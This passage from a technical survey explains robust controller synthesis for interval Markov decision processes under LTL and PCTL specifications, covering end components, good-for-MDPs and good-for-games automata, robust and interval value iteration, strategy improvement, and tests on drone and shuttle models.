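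An end component is accepting if a run that keeps visiting all its states satisfies the acceptance condition. For Büchi, it must contain an accepting state. For parity, its highest number must be even. For Rabin, it must contain a state from some $G_i$ and none from the matching $B_i$. With parity and Rabin conditions, an end component that is not accepting may contain a smaller one that is, for example one that leaves out a state with a high odd number, so planners have to search inside end components that are not accepting. With Büchi conditions, planners need to check only maximal end components, those that no larger one contains, and algorithms find all of these in polynomial time.

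The definition of an end component refers only to which transitions are possible, so under graph-preserving uncertainty the end components are the same in every admissible model. Nature can still change the probabilities at every step, so de Alfaro's theorem for a fixed MDP does not apply directly. We can extend it using the lower bounds on the transition probabilities. Let ε be the smallest positive lower bound.

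Suppose a run has entered an accepting end component with $n$ states and at most $k$ retained actions in each state. From then on, the policy picks uniformly among the retained actions. Whatever transition probabilities nature chooses, the run visits any given state of the component within the next $n-1$ steps with probability at least $(\varepsilon/k)^{n-1}$. This bound applies again after every $n-1$ steps, so the run visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1 and satisfies the formula.

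Under any policy and any strategy of nature, if a run uses action $a$ in state $s$ infinitely often and $a$ can lead to $s'$, then the run also visits $s'$ infinitely often with probability 1, because each use of $a$ leads to $s'$ with probability at least ε. The recurring actions therefore never lead outside the recurring states. These states can also reach one another, because the run keeps returning to all of them. The recurring states and actions thus form an end component, which is accepting if the run satisfies the formula.

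A policy's probability of satisfying the formula is therefore at most its probability of reaching an accepting end component. A policy that switches to the random choices above once it reaches one makes the two probabilities equal. The best guaranteed probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the best guaranteed probability of reaching the union of the accepting end components. The argument needs a positive lower bound on the transition probabilities, and it is not quite enough that every transition is always possible. If the engineers allowed any probability greater than 0 and up to 0.20, nature could halve the probability at every visit, and the transition might never occur.

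In the robot's product, the only accepting end component is (office, $q_2$) with the action "wait". The state (stairwell, $q_3$) is also an end component, but a rejecting one. Moving back and forth between (office, $q_2$) and (storeroom, $q_2$) does not form an end component, because every crossing can end in the stairwell. The task is therefore to reach (office, $q_2$). The robot does so with probability 0.90 by the ramp and with a worst-case probability of 0.80 by the corridor, the same guarantees as before.

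Weininger and colleagues give a three-state model where the end components depend on nature's choice. A run of the product must visit a good state infinitely often and a bad state only finitely often. A transition leads from the bad state back to the start, and the lower bound on its probability is 0. If nature makes the probability positive, the three states can form a single end component, and the run reaches the good state with probability 1 and can stay there. If nature sets it to 0, the component splits in two and the run gets stuck in the bad state with probability 0.5. Any positive lower bound on that transition would raise the guaranteed probability of satisfying the specification from 0.5 to 1.

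### From the product back to the robot

A memoryless policy on the product assigns an action to each pair $(s,q)$. The robot's controller can follow this policy by storing $q$. At each step, it looks up the action for the current pair, performs it, and replaces $q$ with $\delta(q,L(s))$. This gives a finite-memory policy on the original MDP, with one memory value per automaton state.

In the delivery task, the robot waits in the office in both $q_1$ and $q_2$, so it does not need the memory, but the car that must visit the petrol station exactly once needs it because the right move from home depends on whether the car has already been to the station.

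Bahmani and colleagues show that, with a deterministic parity automaton, some memoryless deterministic policy on the product achieves the best guarantee of any policy, including those that use memory or randomisation. They treat the product as a game between the policy and nature. In finite games of this kind, both players have optimal strategies that are memoryless and deterministic, so the argument also covers general interval MDPs.

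### How large the automaton can get

Automata for LTL formulas can be far larger than the robot's. The usual way to build a deterministic automaton has two steps, each of which can cause exponential growth. The first step is to build a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same label and accepts a trace if at least one of its runs on that trace succeeds. The second is to make it deterministic, essentially by tracking all those runs at once. By the bound that Bahmani and colleagues use, a nondeterministic automaton with $s$ states becomes a deterministic parity automaton with about $(s!)^2$ states and $2s+1$ numbers. For $s=5$ that is up to 14,400 states, and the product with an MDP of 1,000 states could have 14.4 million.

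*One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) translates LTL formulas into automata of asymptotically optimal worst-case size, which is singly exponential in the length of the formula for nondeterministic Büchi automata and doubly exponential for deterministic Rabin automata. Better translations can therefore help with particular formulas but cannot remove the double exponential. Methods that avoid automata also take doubly exponential time in the worst case, because model checking ordinary MDPs against LTL formulas is complete for doubly exponential time, according to *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013).

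An example in *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) shows where the growth comes from. The traces are sequences of 0, 1 and #, and the property is that infinitely often a # comes exactly $n$ steps after a 1, with no other # in between. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton needs only $n+2$ states, because it can choose a 1 to start counting from and visit the accepting state if the next # comes exactly $n$ steps later. A deterministic automaton cannot make this choice, so it has to keep track of recent symbols, and with a Büchi condition it needs at least $2^{n-1}$ states. For $n=20$, that is 22 states against at least 524,288.

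### Choices that depend on the future

Nondeterministic automata are also convenient because they can express every ω-regular property with just a Büchi condition. In the product, the policy must choose among the automaton's possible next states as well as choosing an action, and both choices can depend only on the run so far. By definition, though, a trace is accepted if any run on it succeeds, even one whose choices depend on later labels.

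Schewe and colleagues illustrate the difference with a Markov chain that first produces the letter *a* and then produces *a* forever with probability 1/3 or *b* forever with probability 2/3. Their automaton accepts both traces, so the true probability of acceptance is 1. But on reading the first *a*, the automaton must move either to a state that accepts only further *a*s or to one that accepts only *b*s. The better choice is the *b* state, so the product gives 2/3. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which the automaton accepts every trace over *a* and *b*, but a successful run must predict each next letter. If a fair coin produces the letters, the true probability is 1, but the product gives 0.

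The product can underestimate the probability of success but never overestimate it, because the automaton has a successful run only on a trace that satisfies the formula. A guarantee from such a product is still correct, but it may be too low to be useful, and the policy that maximises it may be poor.

### Good-for-MDPs automata

Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if, for every finite MDP, the highest probability of an accepting run in the product equals the highest probability of producing a trace in the automaton's language. Deterministic automata have this property, as do the usual limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which make no nondeterministic choices after their first accepting transition. For FG dropoff, such an automaton waits in its starting state, where it may at any time commit to *dropoff* holding from then on. It can't undo this choice if *dropoff* later fails.

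These automata do not need foresight because every run of a finite MDP ends up in an end component, where the same finite sequences of labels recur. For the automaton that counts $n$ steps from a 1 to a #, if the end component can produce the right sequence, each attempt to count succeeds with some fixed positive probability. The policy can try infinitely often, so with probability 1 it succeeds infinitely often. With the automaton for FG dropoff, the policy can wait to commit until the run has entered an end component where every state has the label *dropoff*.

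The policy must also avoid a fatal choice before the run gets there. Schewe and colleagues prove that a policy can always do this in a good-for-MDPs automaton, using only the labels so far to choose transitions that preserve every continuation the automaton could still accept. They also show that an exponential-time algorithm can decide whether a given Büchi automaton is good for MDPs, but the problem is PSPACE-hard, so a fast general test is unlikely. In practice, planners use constructions that guarantee the property. One by Hahn and colleagues turns a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with $s$ states into a good-for-MDPs automaton with at most $3^s$ states and at most two possible next states per label. For $s=5$ the bound is 243 states, compared with 14,400 for the deterministic parity automaton.

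### Good-for-games automata and the role of zero

Henzinger and Piterman had earlier defined a stricter class for problems with an opponent. In their letter game, one player supplies a trace letter by letter, and after each letter the other extends a run of the automaton. The second player wins if the run succeeds or the completed trace is not in the automaton's language. An automaton is good for games if the second player has a winning strategy. Equivalently, according to *On the Succinctness of Alternating Parity Good-for-Games Automata* (2020), taking the product of the automaton with any game over its language does not change who wins. Every good-for-games automaton is good for MDPs, but some automata that are good for MDPs are not good for games.

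An interval MDP combines features of an MDP and a game, because chance picks the next state but an opponent picks the probabilities. Bahmani and colleagues show that good-for-MDPs automata give the correct guaranteed probability when the intervals are graph-preserving, but only good-for-games automata do so for interval MDPs in general.

When the intervals are graph-preserving, nature can make a sequence of labels less likely but not impossible. Under the right actions, a sequence of $n$ transitions that an end component allows has probability at least $\varepsilon^n$, so repeated attempts still succeed infinitely often. When a lower bound is 0, nature can observe the policy's choice for the automaton and then remove the transition needed to make that choice correct.

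A concrete failure is easy to construct using an automaton by Esparza and colleagues for FG *a* ∨ FG *b*. Suppose a door starts open. At each step it jams shut with a probability in [0, 1], and once shut it never opens again. The specification is FG open ∨ FG shut, which means that eventually the door stays open or shut for good. Every possible run satisfies it, so the guaranteed probability is 1. The automaton is limit-deterministic and good for MDPs. It waits until it commits either to "open from now on", which it can do only on reading *open*, or to "shut from now on", which it can do only on reading *shut*.

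Nature keeps the door open for as long as the automaton waits. If the policy never commits, the run makes no accepting transition and is rejected. If the policy commits to "open", nature sets the jamming probability to 1, the next label is *shut*, and the run is also rejected. The product therefore gives a guarantee of 0 even though the specification always holds. With the interval [0.05, 1], the door eventually jams with probability 1, so the policy can wait for the first *shut* before it commits, and the product correctly gives 1.

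A good-for-games automaton avoids this failure because its choices can follow the winning strategy in the letter game. That strategy produces a successful run on every trace in the language, however nature shapes it. Bahmani and colleagues show that nothing weaker suffices, because interval MDPs can represent games. An interval of [0, 1] on each of several outcomes lets nature pick one of them, just as an opponent picks a move. An automaton that works for all interval MDPs must therefore also work for games.

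The stricter requirement can make automata much larger. Schewe and colleagues point out that good-for-games Büchi automata are at most quadratically smaller than deterministic ones, so for the property with $n+2$ states above they still grow exponentially with $n$. They also cannot express every ω-regular property, so planners for general interval MDPs need parity conditions. Esparza and colleagues give one way to translate LTL into a deterministic parity automaton, by first building a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. They prove that the automata that come from LTL have a special structure that keeps the total growth doubly exponential, whereas combining the general bounds for the two steps would give a triple exponential bound. On several families of formulas, their implementation outperformed SPOT, a standard library for such translations. Bahmani and colleagues, by contrast, first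 checked that each of their test models was graph-preserving, so they could use SPOT to produce good-for-MDPs Büchi automata without making them deterministic.

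## Computing the worst-case probability when the possible transitions are known

With graph-preserving uncertainty, satisfying the specification reduces to reaching a known set of states in the product model. The methods in this section compute the best guaranteed probability of reaching that set and a policy that achieves it. They also assume rectangular uncertainty, which means the worst distribution can be chosen separately for each state and action.

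### The worst-case equation

Let $T$ be the set of states to reach and $Z$ the set of states from which no path leads to $T$. Graph analysis finds both. The guaranteed probability $V(s)$ is 1 in $T$ and 0 in $Z$, and in every other state it satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s').$$

This is the robust Bellman equation for reachability. It has no discount factor, so it may have several solutions, and the guaranteed probability is the smallest of them.

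Robust value iteration approaches that solution from below. It starts with 1 in $T$ and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side to all states. After $n$ rounds, $V_n(s)$ is the highest probability of reaching $T$ within $n$ steps that a policy can guarantee from $s$. In the delivery task, the first round gives (office, $q_1$) the value 1, because the robot can wait there. The second gives the storeroom 0.90, the larger of 0.80 for the corridor and 0.90 for the ramp. The third gives the dock 0.90 as well, after which these values stay the same.

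### Nature's inner problem

Each round solves the minimisation over $p$ once for each state and action. For intervals, Suilen and colleagues describe an algorithm that only needs to sort the possible next states by their current values. Suppose an action has three possible next states, with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and lower bounds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The algorithm first assigns each state its lower bound, which uses 0.5 of the probability. It then assigns the remaining 0.5 in order of increasing value, moving to the next state whenever one reaches its upper bound.

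| Value of next state | Bounds | Lower bound | Added | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | [0.1, 0.5] | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | [0.2, 0.6] | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | [0.2, 0.6] | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The action's worst-case value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.43. No admissible distribution gives a lower value, because lowering the average would require moving probability to a state with a lower value, and here every such move would break a bound. Sorting in the opposite order gives the best case, 0.71.

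The order of the next states depends on their values and not on the action, so a planner can sort all states once per round and use that order for every state and action. The order can change between rounds, and nature's choice of transition probabilities changes with it.

Listing the corners of the uncertainty set would be a more obvious method, since a linear function always takes its minimum at a corner, but Bahmani and colleagues point out that there can be exponentially many corners. If an action has 21 possible next states, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42, the set has 3,879,876 corners, and the sorting algorithm finds the worst one by ordering 21 numbers.

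### Interval, L₁ and likelihood sets

An $L_1$ set contains all distributions whose entries differ from an estimate by at most $d$ in total. Sorting the next states by value solves the inner problem here too. Nature moves $d/2$ of probability to the lowest-value state, taking it from the highest-value state first and emptying each state before taking from the next.

A likelihood set contains the distributions that explain the observed data well enough. If $h(s')$ is the observed frequency of each next state, the set consists of all $p$ with

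$$\sum_{s'}h(s')\log p(s')\ \ge\ \beta,$$

where a lower β admits more distributions. If every next state has appeared in the data, the method of Lagrange multipliers shows that the worst distribution has the form $p(s')=\lambda h(s')/(V(s')+\nu)$. The number λ makes the probabilities sum to 1, so only ν is left to find, and a planner can do that by bisection. This takes more work than a sort but is still cheap.

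An example with four next states shows how the shape of the set affects the guarantee. The states have values 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and each has an estimated probability of 0.25, so the average value is 0.50. Both sets in the table allow any single probability to rise to at most 0.35. The third column gives the result of replacing each set with the tightest intervals that contain it.

| Uncertainty set | Worst-case average | Worst case with intervals instead |
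|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ with $d=0.2$ | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Likelihood with $\beta=-1.4095$ | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Intervals are more pessimistic because they let nature push several probabilities to their limits at once. In the $L_1$ set, raising one entry to 0.35 uses up the whole error margin. The intervals around that set let nature raise two entries to 0.35 and lower the other two to 0.15. Puggelli, Li and colleagues argue in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* that intervals are also more pessimistic than likelihood sets. They cite a portfolio problem in which the solution under an interval model puts all the money into one asset, while the solution under an ellipsoidal model spreads it.

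The shape of the set also determines whether the uncertainty preserves the graph. An $L_1$ set with $d=0.2$ around an estimated slide probability of 0.05 contains distributions that give the slide probability 0. Every distribution in a likelihood set gives each observed transition positive probability, because $\log p$ tends to minus infinity as $p$ tends to 0.

### Knowing when to stop

Value iteration from below does not show how far its current values are from the true ones. The usual rule is to stop when a round changes the values by less than a small threshold. *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) gives an example with fixed probabilities where this rule fails badly. A run starts in the middle of a row of 21 states and succeeds if it reaches the left end before the right. The first move goes left or right with equal probability. After that, each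 move continues in the same direction with probability 0.5 and otherwise sends the run back to the middle. By symmetry, the probability of success is 0.5.

With a threshold of 0.001, PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, stopped after 10 rounds on this model and returned 0.000977. With a threshold on the relative change, it stopped after 780 rounds and returned 0.198. It gave no warning in either case that the result might be wrong.

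A guarantee remains valid if the iteration stops early, because every $V_n$ is a lower bound on the true value. But engineers who need a probability of at least 0.4 would conclude from either result that no policy achieves it.

Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, adds a second, upper sequence that starts at 1 in every state outside $Z$ and applies the same update. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the algorithm can stop as soon as the sequences are within ε of each other. On the row of 21 states, interval iteration took 10,548 rounds and returned the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

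### Why upper bounds stall

The sequence from above does not always decrease. If the delivery robot can wait in the storeroom, the update $U=\max\{U,\,0.90\}$ keeps the storeroom's upper value $U$ at 1. The same can happen in any end component outside $T$.

Haddad and Monmege remove the problem before iterating by merging each end component into a single state and keeping only the actions that can leave it. This does not change the answer, because a policy can move between any two states of the component with probability 1, so they all have the same value. A component with no way out becomes part of $Z$. In the delivery task, merging deletes the waiting action, and the storeroom's upper value drops to 0.90.

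After merging, every run ends in $T$ or $Z$ with probability 1. Let $I$ be a number of steps such that a run from any state can end within $I$ steps, and let $\eta$ be the smallest positive transition probability. In each block of $I$ steps, a run ends with probability at least $\eta^I$, so after $nI$ rounds the two sequences differ by at most $(1-\eta^I)^n$. For the row of 21 states, $I=10$ and $\eta=0.5$, which gives a bound of 70,710 rounds, about seven times as many as the algorithm needed.

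Haddad and Monmege prove this for ordinary MDPs. They also treat interval MDPs, but there the policy chooses the distribution as well as the action, so nature is not adversarial. The argument also holds for an adversarial nature if the uncertainty is graph-preserving. Nature can then delay the end of a run, but the bound of $(1-\eta^I)^n$ still holds, where η is the smallest positive lower bound on the transition probabilities. Nature also cannot block movement inside an end component, so merging remains correct.

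Merging states is harder in games where an opponent controls moves outright. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) explains that the right groups then depend on the values the algorithm is trying to compute, so its method groups states only temporarily, according to the current estimates.

Interval iteration can be slow. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes a small MDP on which the probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm each needed about 300,000 iterations. The convergence proof also assumes exact arithmetic. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) notes that floating-point computation may not converge to a unique fixed point. Rounding lower values down and upper values up keeps both bounds valid, but a gap between them may remain.

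### Forcing the upper values down

Bahmani and colleagues merge only the accepting end components and handle the others during the iteration. At every update they multiply the new upper value by a contraction factor α slightly below 1, and stop once no upper value exceeds the corresponding lower value. With α = 0.99, the storeroom's upper value falls below 0.90 after 11 rounds. In their own example, the upper value would stay at 1 without the factor, while the lower value quickly settles at 0.1.

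The algorithm returns the lower values, so it never overstates the guarantee. For every ε, there is provably some α that makes the result at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the true value. In the proof, α is chosen so that $\alpha^n$ is close to 1, where $n$ is a number of steps within which a policy achieves nearly all of its eventual success probability.

However, engineers do not usually know $n$ in advance, and the algorithm gives no sign that α was too small. The contracted values are upper bounds only on a discounted version of the probability, so they can fall below the true probability. Suppose a robot reaches its goal with probability 0.009 at each step, fails permanently with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays where it is. Its true probability of success is 0.90. With α = 0.99, the two sequences cross after 91 rounds and the algorithm returns 0.54. With α = 0.9999, it returns 0.89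 after about 470 rounds. Choosing a discount factor for a reward poses the same difficulty. Interval iteration on the merged model avoids this problem because its upper values remain upper bounds on the true probability.

### The method of Wolff, Topcu and Murray

Wolff, Topcu and Murray combined these ideas for LTL in 2011. They built the product model, then transformed it into an equivalent one that meets the assumptions of stochastic shortest path problems, in which a run accumulates costs until it reaches a final state. These assumptions rule out runs that circulate forever at no cost, such as one that waits forever in the storeroom. On the transformed model, robust dynamic programming converges to the guaranteed probability. They then ran the resulting policy on the dynamical system from which they had built the MDP.

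According to the abstract of *Robust control of uncertain Markov Decision Processes with temporal logic specifications*, finding a policy within ε of the best guarantee takes $O(\log 1/\varepsilon)$ times as much computation as the same task without uncertainty. Bisection adds a factor of this kind when it solves the inner problem, since each halving of the search range gains one binary digit of accuracy. Tightening the accuracy from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore roughly doubles the factor.

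### Improving nature's choices

Value iteration only approaches the guaranteed probability. Haddad and Monmege show how to recover exact values from interval iteration by rounding if all probabilities are fractions, but their bound on the number of iterations grows exponentially with the number of states. For 20 states with every branch a fair coin toss, the bound is about 67 billion.

Strategy improvement computes exact values in a different way. It fixes one side's choices, computes the other side's best response, and then revises the fixed choices. Bahmani and colleagues fix nature's choices:

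1. Pick any admissible distribution for every state and action.
2. Solve the resulting ordinary MDP by linear programming, which gives the best policy against these distributions and its values.
3. For every state and action, use the sorting algorithm to find the distribution that is worst under these values.
4. Return to step 2 with the new distributions, and stop when the values no longer fall.

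In the delivery task, suppose nature starts with a slide probability of 0.05 on the corridor. The best policy then takes the corridor, with a value of 0.95. Nature raises the slide probability to 0.20, and the best policy switches to the ramp, with a value of 0.90. Nature cannot lower the value any further, so the algorithm stops with the correct guarantee of 0.90.

Nature's revisions can only lower the values, and the algorithm needs to check only the finitely many corners of nature's uncertainty sets, so it terminates. In exact arithmetic it returns the optimal policy and its exact guarantee. In floating-point arithmetic, two next states with almost equal values can repeatedly swap places in the order, which could make the algorithm cycle. The algorithm therefore stops as soon as the sum of all values fails to decrease.

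This algorithm can also fail without graph preservation. For example, the waiting robot moves to the goal with a probability in [0, 0.2] at each step, so its guaranteed probability of reaching the goal is 0. If nature starts by choosing 0.2, the robot reaches the goal almost surely, and both the goal and the waiting state have the value 1. Every distribution over these two states then gives the same average value, so the algorithm finds no improvement for nature and wrongly stops at 1.

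The older form of strategy improvement fixes the policy and computes nature's best response to it. Suilen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this form seemed to be the preferred way to solve robust MDPs because it solves fewer inner problems than value iteration, but they knew of no extensive experiment that confirmed this. Bahmani and colleagues object that nature's best response takes a lot of computation to find, since it leads to a linear program with one variable for each corner. Their version uses a linear program no larger than the one for an ordinary MDP.

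### Tests on a drone and a shuttle

Bahmani and colleagues tested both of their algorithms on graph-preserving interval MDPs that approximate two continuous systems: a drone that must reach a target safely despite disturbances, and a spacecraft that must follow a trajectory.

| Benchmark | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | 787 to 2,430 | 0.52 to 14.9 million |
| Shuttle | 3,200 to 7,200 | 1 to 6 million |

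The largest drone model has more than 6,000 transitions per state, so finding the worst-case transition probabilities is a large part of the computation. The specifications range from F reach (eventually reach the target) to formulas that combine several recurring conditions. One of these formulas requires the system to reach the target infinitely often if it returns to its initial region infinitely often and is infinitely often free of deadlock.

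Both algorithms handled all the model sizes on 8 processor cores with 64 GB of memory. The graph analysis took little computation compared with the numerical part. FG reach ∧ G ¬deadlock, which requires the system to reach the target region, stay there and never deadlock, was among the slowest specifications. On a model with 1,600 states and the specification GF reach, strategy improvement converged after about five iterations, and value iteration approached the same answer from above and below.

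The paper's main text and appendix differ on which algorithm is faster. The main text describes the running times as comparable, with strategy improvement sometimes slower because each of its iterations takes longer. The appendix reports that strategy improvement was consistently faster on the drone models. Either way, computing exact values did not take much longer than computing approximate ones. The tests did not compare the new algorithms with interval iteration on a merged model or with the older, policy-first form of strategy improvement.

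### Nested probability bounds in PCTL

LTL synthesis computes one probability for the whole formula. A PCTL formula can nest several probability bounds, and algorithms evaluate these from the inside out. They compute the set of states that satisfy each subformula, then treat that set as a label when they evaluate the operator that encloses it.

In the delivery robot example, the formula $\mathcal{P}_{\geq 0.9}(\mathrm{F}\,\mathcal{P}_{\geq 0.99}(\mathrm{G}\,\neg \mathit{hazard}))$ is evaluated from the inside out. The inner operator holds where the robot can stay out of the stairwell with probability at least 0.99. Only the office qualifies, because the robot can wait there. The outer operator holds where the robot can reach the office with probability at least 0.9. The robot can do so by the ramp from the storeroom, and therefore from the dock, with probability exactly 0.90.

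In this calculation the robot picks the best action. Puggelli and colleagues instead study verification, where the formula must hold for every policy and every choice by nature. In verification, the inner bound fails even in the office, because some policy sends the robot back through the corridor. No state then satisfies the inner bound, so the robot cannot reach one as the outer bound requires, and the whole formula is false.

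For verification, Puggelli and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm. To check an upper bound on a probability, they need the highest probability that any policy and any admissible distributions can produce. Policy and nature are then on the same side, and the values $x$ are the smallest numbers that satisfy

$$x(s)\ \ge\ \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,x(s')\qquad\text{for every action } a,$$

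with $x$ fixed at 1 and 0 in the states that graph analysis has already settled. Written out for every admissible $p$, this would be infinitely many constraints. Duality, a standard tool of optimisation, replaces them with a few. For intervals, write the next states' values as $x(s')=\lambda-\mu(s')+\kappa(s')$, with $\mu$ and $\kappa$ nonnegative. Then every admissible average is at most

$$\lambda-\sum_{s'}\underline{P}(s,a,s')\,\mu(s')+\sum_{s'}\overline{P}(s,a,s')\,\kappa(s'),$$

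and the best choice of λ, μ and κ makes this bound exact. For the three next states with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the best choice is λ = 0.5, with μ = 0.3 for the lowest and κ = 0.4 for the highest. The bound is 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.71, the best case found earlier by sorting. A single linear program can therefore contain λ, μ and κ as extra unknowns and find all the values at once.

For likelihood and ellipsoidal sets, the linear program becomes a convex one, which can also be solved in polynomial time to any chosen accuracy. The best earlier bound for interval models was co-NP, a class that probably contains problems with no polynomial-time algorithm. Computing the worst-case probability for a formula with a deadline, such as "within $k$ steps", takes time proportional to $k$. Repeatedly squaring the transition matrix would be faster if the probabilities were known, but nature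 may change the matrix at each step.

Numerical error matters more when formulas are nested. If rounding turned the robot's 0.90 into 0.8999999, the storeroom would fail the bound of 0.9, and any enclosing formula would be evaluated with the wrong set of states.

A single linear program of this kind does not work for synthesis, where the policy maximises and nature minimises, because the solutions of the resulting constraint, $x(s)\ge\min_p \sum p(s')x(s')$, do not form a convex set. For example, if nature can choose freely between two next states, $x(s)=0$ is allowed when their values are 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, but not at the midpoint, when both are 0.5. Once the policy is fixed, only nature chooses and duality applies again, so duality would also shrink the exponentially large program that Bahmani and colleagues describe for policy-first strategy improvement.

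Puggelli and colleagues tested their method on a protocol in which several processes, one of them faulty, toss coins to agree on a common value. The faulty process's coin could be biased by a given percentage. With fair coins and four processes, the minimum probability of agreeing on a particular value rises towards 0.5 as a parameter $R$ of the protocol grows. With a possible bias of 1%, it soon falls as $R$ grows, and with 15% it quickly drops to 0. A larger $R$ makes the protocol run longer, which may give the faulty process more chances to interfere.

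The running times show what the uncertainty costs. PRISM solved the same models without any uncertainty.

| States plus transitions | Puggelli and colleagues | PRISM, fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 47,132 | 2.1 s | 196 s |
| 97,888 | 8.3 s | 1 s |
| 1,262,688 | 1,341 s | 2,047 s |
| 14,211,904 | more than 1 hour | 1,860 s |

PRISM's running time depends on how many iterations it needs to converge, while the convex program's depends mainly on the size of the model. A second test used a protocol by which devices choose network addresses. In that test, uncertainty about message loss raised the maximum probability of missing a deadline by a factor of up to about ten.

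### One policy for a nested formula

*Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs* (Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál, 2014) defines PCTL's semantics for synthesis. A bound such as $\mathcal{P}_{\geq 0.9}(\Phi)$ holds in a state if some policy achieves it against every choice by nature. Each probability operator may use its own policy. This keeps the inside-out evaluation simple, but a formula can be true even if no single controller satisfies all of it.

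Suppose the delivery robot can also stay at the dock, and consider $\mathcal{P}_{\geq 1}(\mathrm{G}\,\mathcal{P}_{\geq 0.9}(\mathrm{F}\,\mathit{dropoff}))$, which requires that, at every moment, the robot be able to deliver with probability at least 0.9. The dock satisfies the inner bound because of the ramp, so the formula is true if the robot stays there forever, although it then never delivers anything. If one policy has to meet both bounds, the robot must leave the dock at some point. It then ends up in the stairwell with probability at least 0.10 and can never deliver from there, so no single policy satisfies the formula.

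Synthesising one policy is harder because the same actions must serve every operator. The inside-out method finds the best action for each operator separately and doesn't have to reconcile these choices. A single policy must keep track of every bound it still has to meet, and an action that helps meet one bound may make another impossible to meet. Combining goals is hard even without nesting. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that finding a robust randomised policy for several objectives in an interval MDP is PSPACE-hard. For many tasks, engineers can avoid the difficulty by writing one LTL formula with a single probability bound.

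Hashemi and colleagues use their definition to shrink models before solving them. They merge states that behave alike, which preserves the truth of all PCTL formulas. They define "alike" one way for synthesis and another for verification. They tested the verification version on a model of computers sharing a network cable. With five computers, it reduced the model from 751,905 states to 90,538. The time needed to find which states to merge can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states per action, but in this model that number was never more than two.

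### Software

In their 2024 survey, Suilen and colleagues described software for robust MDPs as still limited. PRISM and Storm both supported basic model checking of interval MDPs. PRISM had more support for writing such models, while Storm was stronger on parametric MDPs, in which transition probabilities are formulas over shared unknowns. Suilen and colleagues called for support for $L_1$ sets and for a wider range of objectives, including temporal logic.

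Two tools from 2024 are designed for speed. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) is a Julia package that runs value iteration on interval MDPs and can use graphics processors. In the paper's examples, it needed substantially less time and memory than existing tools. Wooding and Lavaei's *IMPaCT* (2024) builds interval MDPs from continuous systems in parallel and solves them by interval iteration, for safety, reachability and reach-avoid specifications. For general LTL specifications, Bahmani and colleagues wrote their own solver in Python in 2026 and published the code.

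## When the uncertainty can remove transitions

If the engineers write [0, 0.20] for the slide probability, nature may set it to 0, which removes the transition into the stairwell. Removing it only helps the robot, so the guarantees of 0.80 for the corridor and 0.90 for the ramp do not change. A lower bound of 0 is harmful when the policy needs the transition. In the extreme case, several next states each have the interval [0, 1], and nature chooses which of them comes next.

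The methods of the previous section rely on a single graph analysis, which no longer covers every admissible model when the uncertainty can remove transitions. The problem then becomes a stochastic game, in which two players and chance take turns to move.

### Nature picks a corner

An uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many distributions, but a game needs only finitely many of them if linear inequalities define the set, as they do for intervals and $L_1$ sets. Every distribution in such a set is a weighted average of its corners, so nature can produce any of them by picking a corner at random with the right weights. Bahmani and colleagues use this to turn the product model into a stochastic parity game. Each step of the product becomes three moves:

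1. At $(s,q)$, the policy picks an action $a$.
2. At $(s,q,a)$, nature picks a corner $p$ of the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$.
3. At $(s,q,a,p)$, chance draws the next state $s'$ with probability $p(s')$, and the automaton moves from $q$ to $\delta(q,L(s))$.

All three positions have the same parity number as $q$, so a run of the game succeeds exactly when the matching run of the product does. In the storeroom, nature has two corners for the corridor, with slide probabilities 0 and 0.20, and one for the ramp.

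Both sides have optimal strategies that are memoryless and deterministic, so nature's worst case is one fixed corner of the uncertainty set for each product state and action. It also doesn't matter which side commits to its whole strategy first.

The game can be exponentially larger than the model. The previous section's action with 21 next states has 3,879,876 corners, and each becomes a position in the game. With 31 next states and intervals of the same kind, a single action in one state has about 4.8 billion corners.

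### Winning without reaching the winning region

The almost-sure winning region is the set of states from which some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1. Under graph-preserving uncertainty, the best guaranteed probability of satisfying the specification equals the best guaranteed probability of reaching this region, which planners can compute. Bahmani and colleagues show that the two probabilities may not be equal in interval MDPs in general. In their example, a policy can satisfy a Büchi condition with probability 2/3 but reach the almost-sure winning region with probability only 1/3.

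A model with four states has the same values. A run succeeds if it visits *hub* or *win* infinitely often. Once a run enters *win* or *lose*, it stays there.

| State | Action | Next states |
|---|---|---|
| *hub* | a | *hub*: [0, 1]; *gate*: [0, 1] |
| *hub* | b | *win*: 1/3; *lose*: 2/3 |
| *gate* | continue | *win*: 2/3; *lose*: 1/3 |

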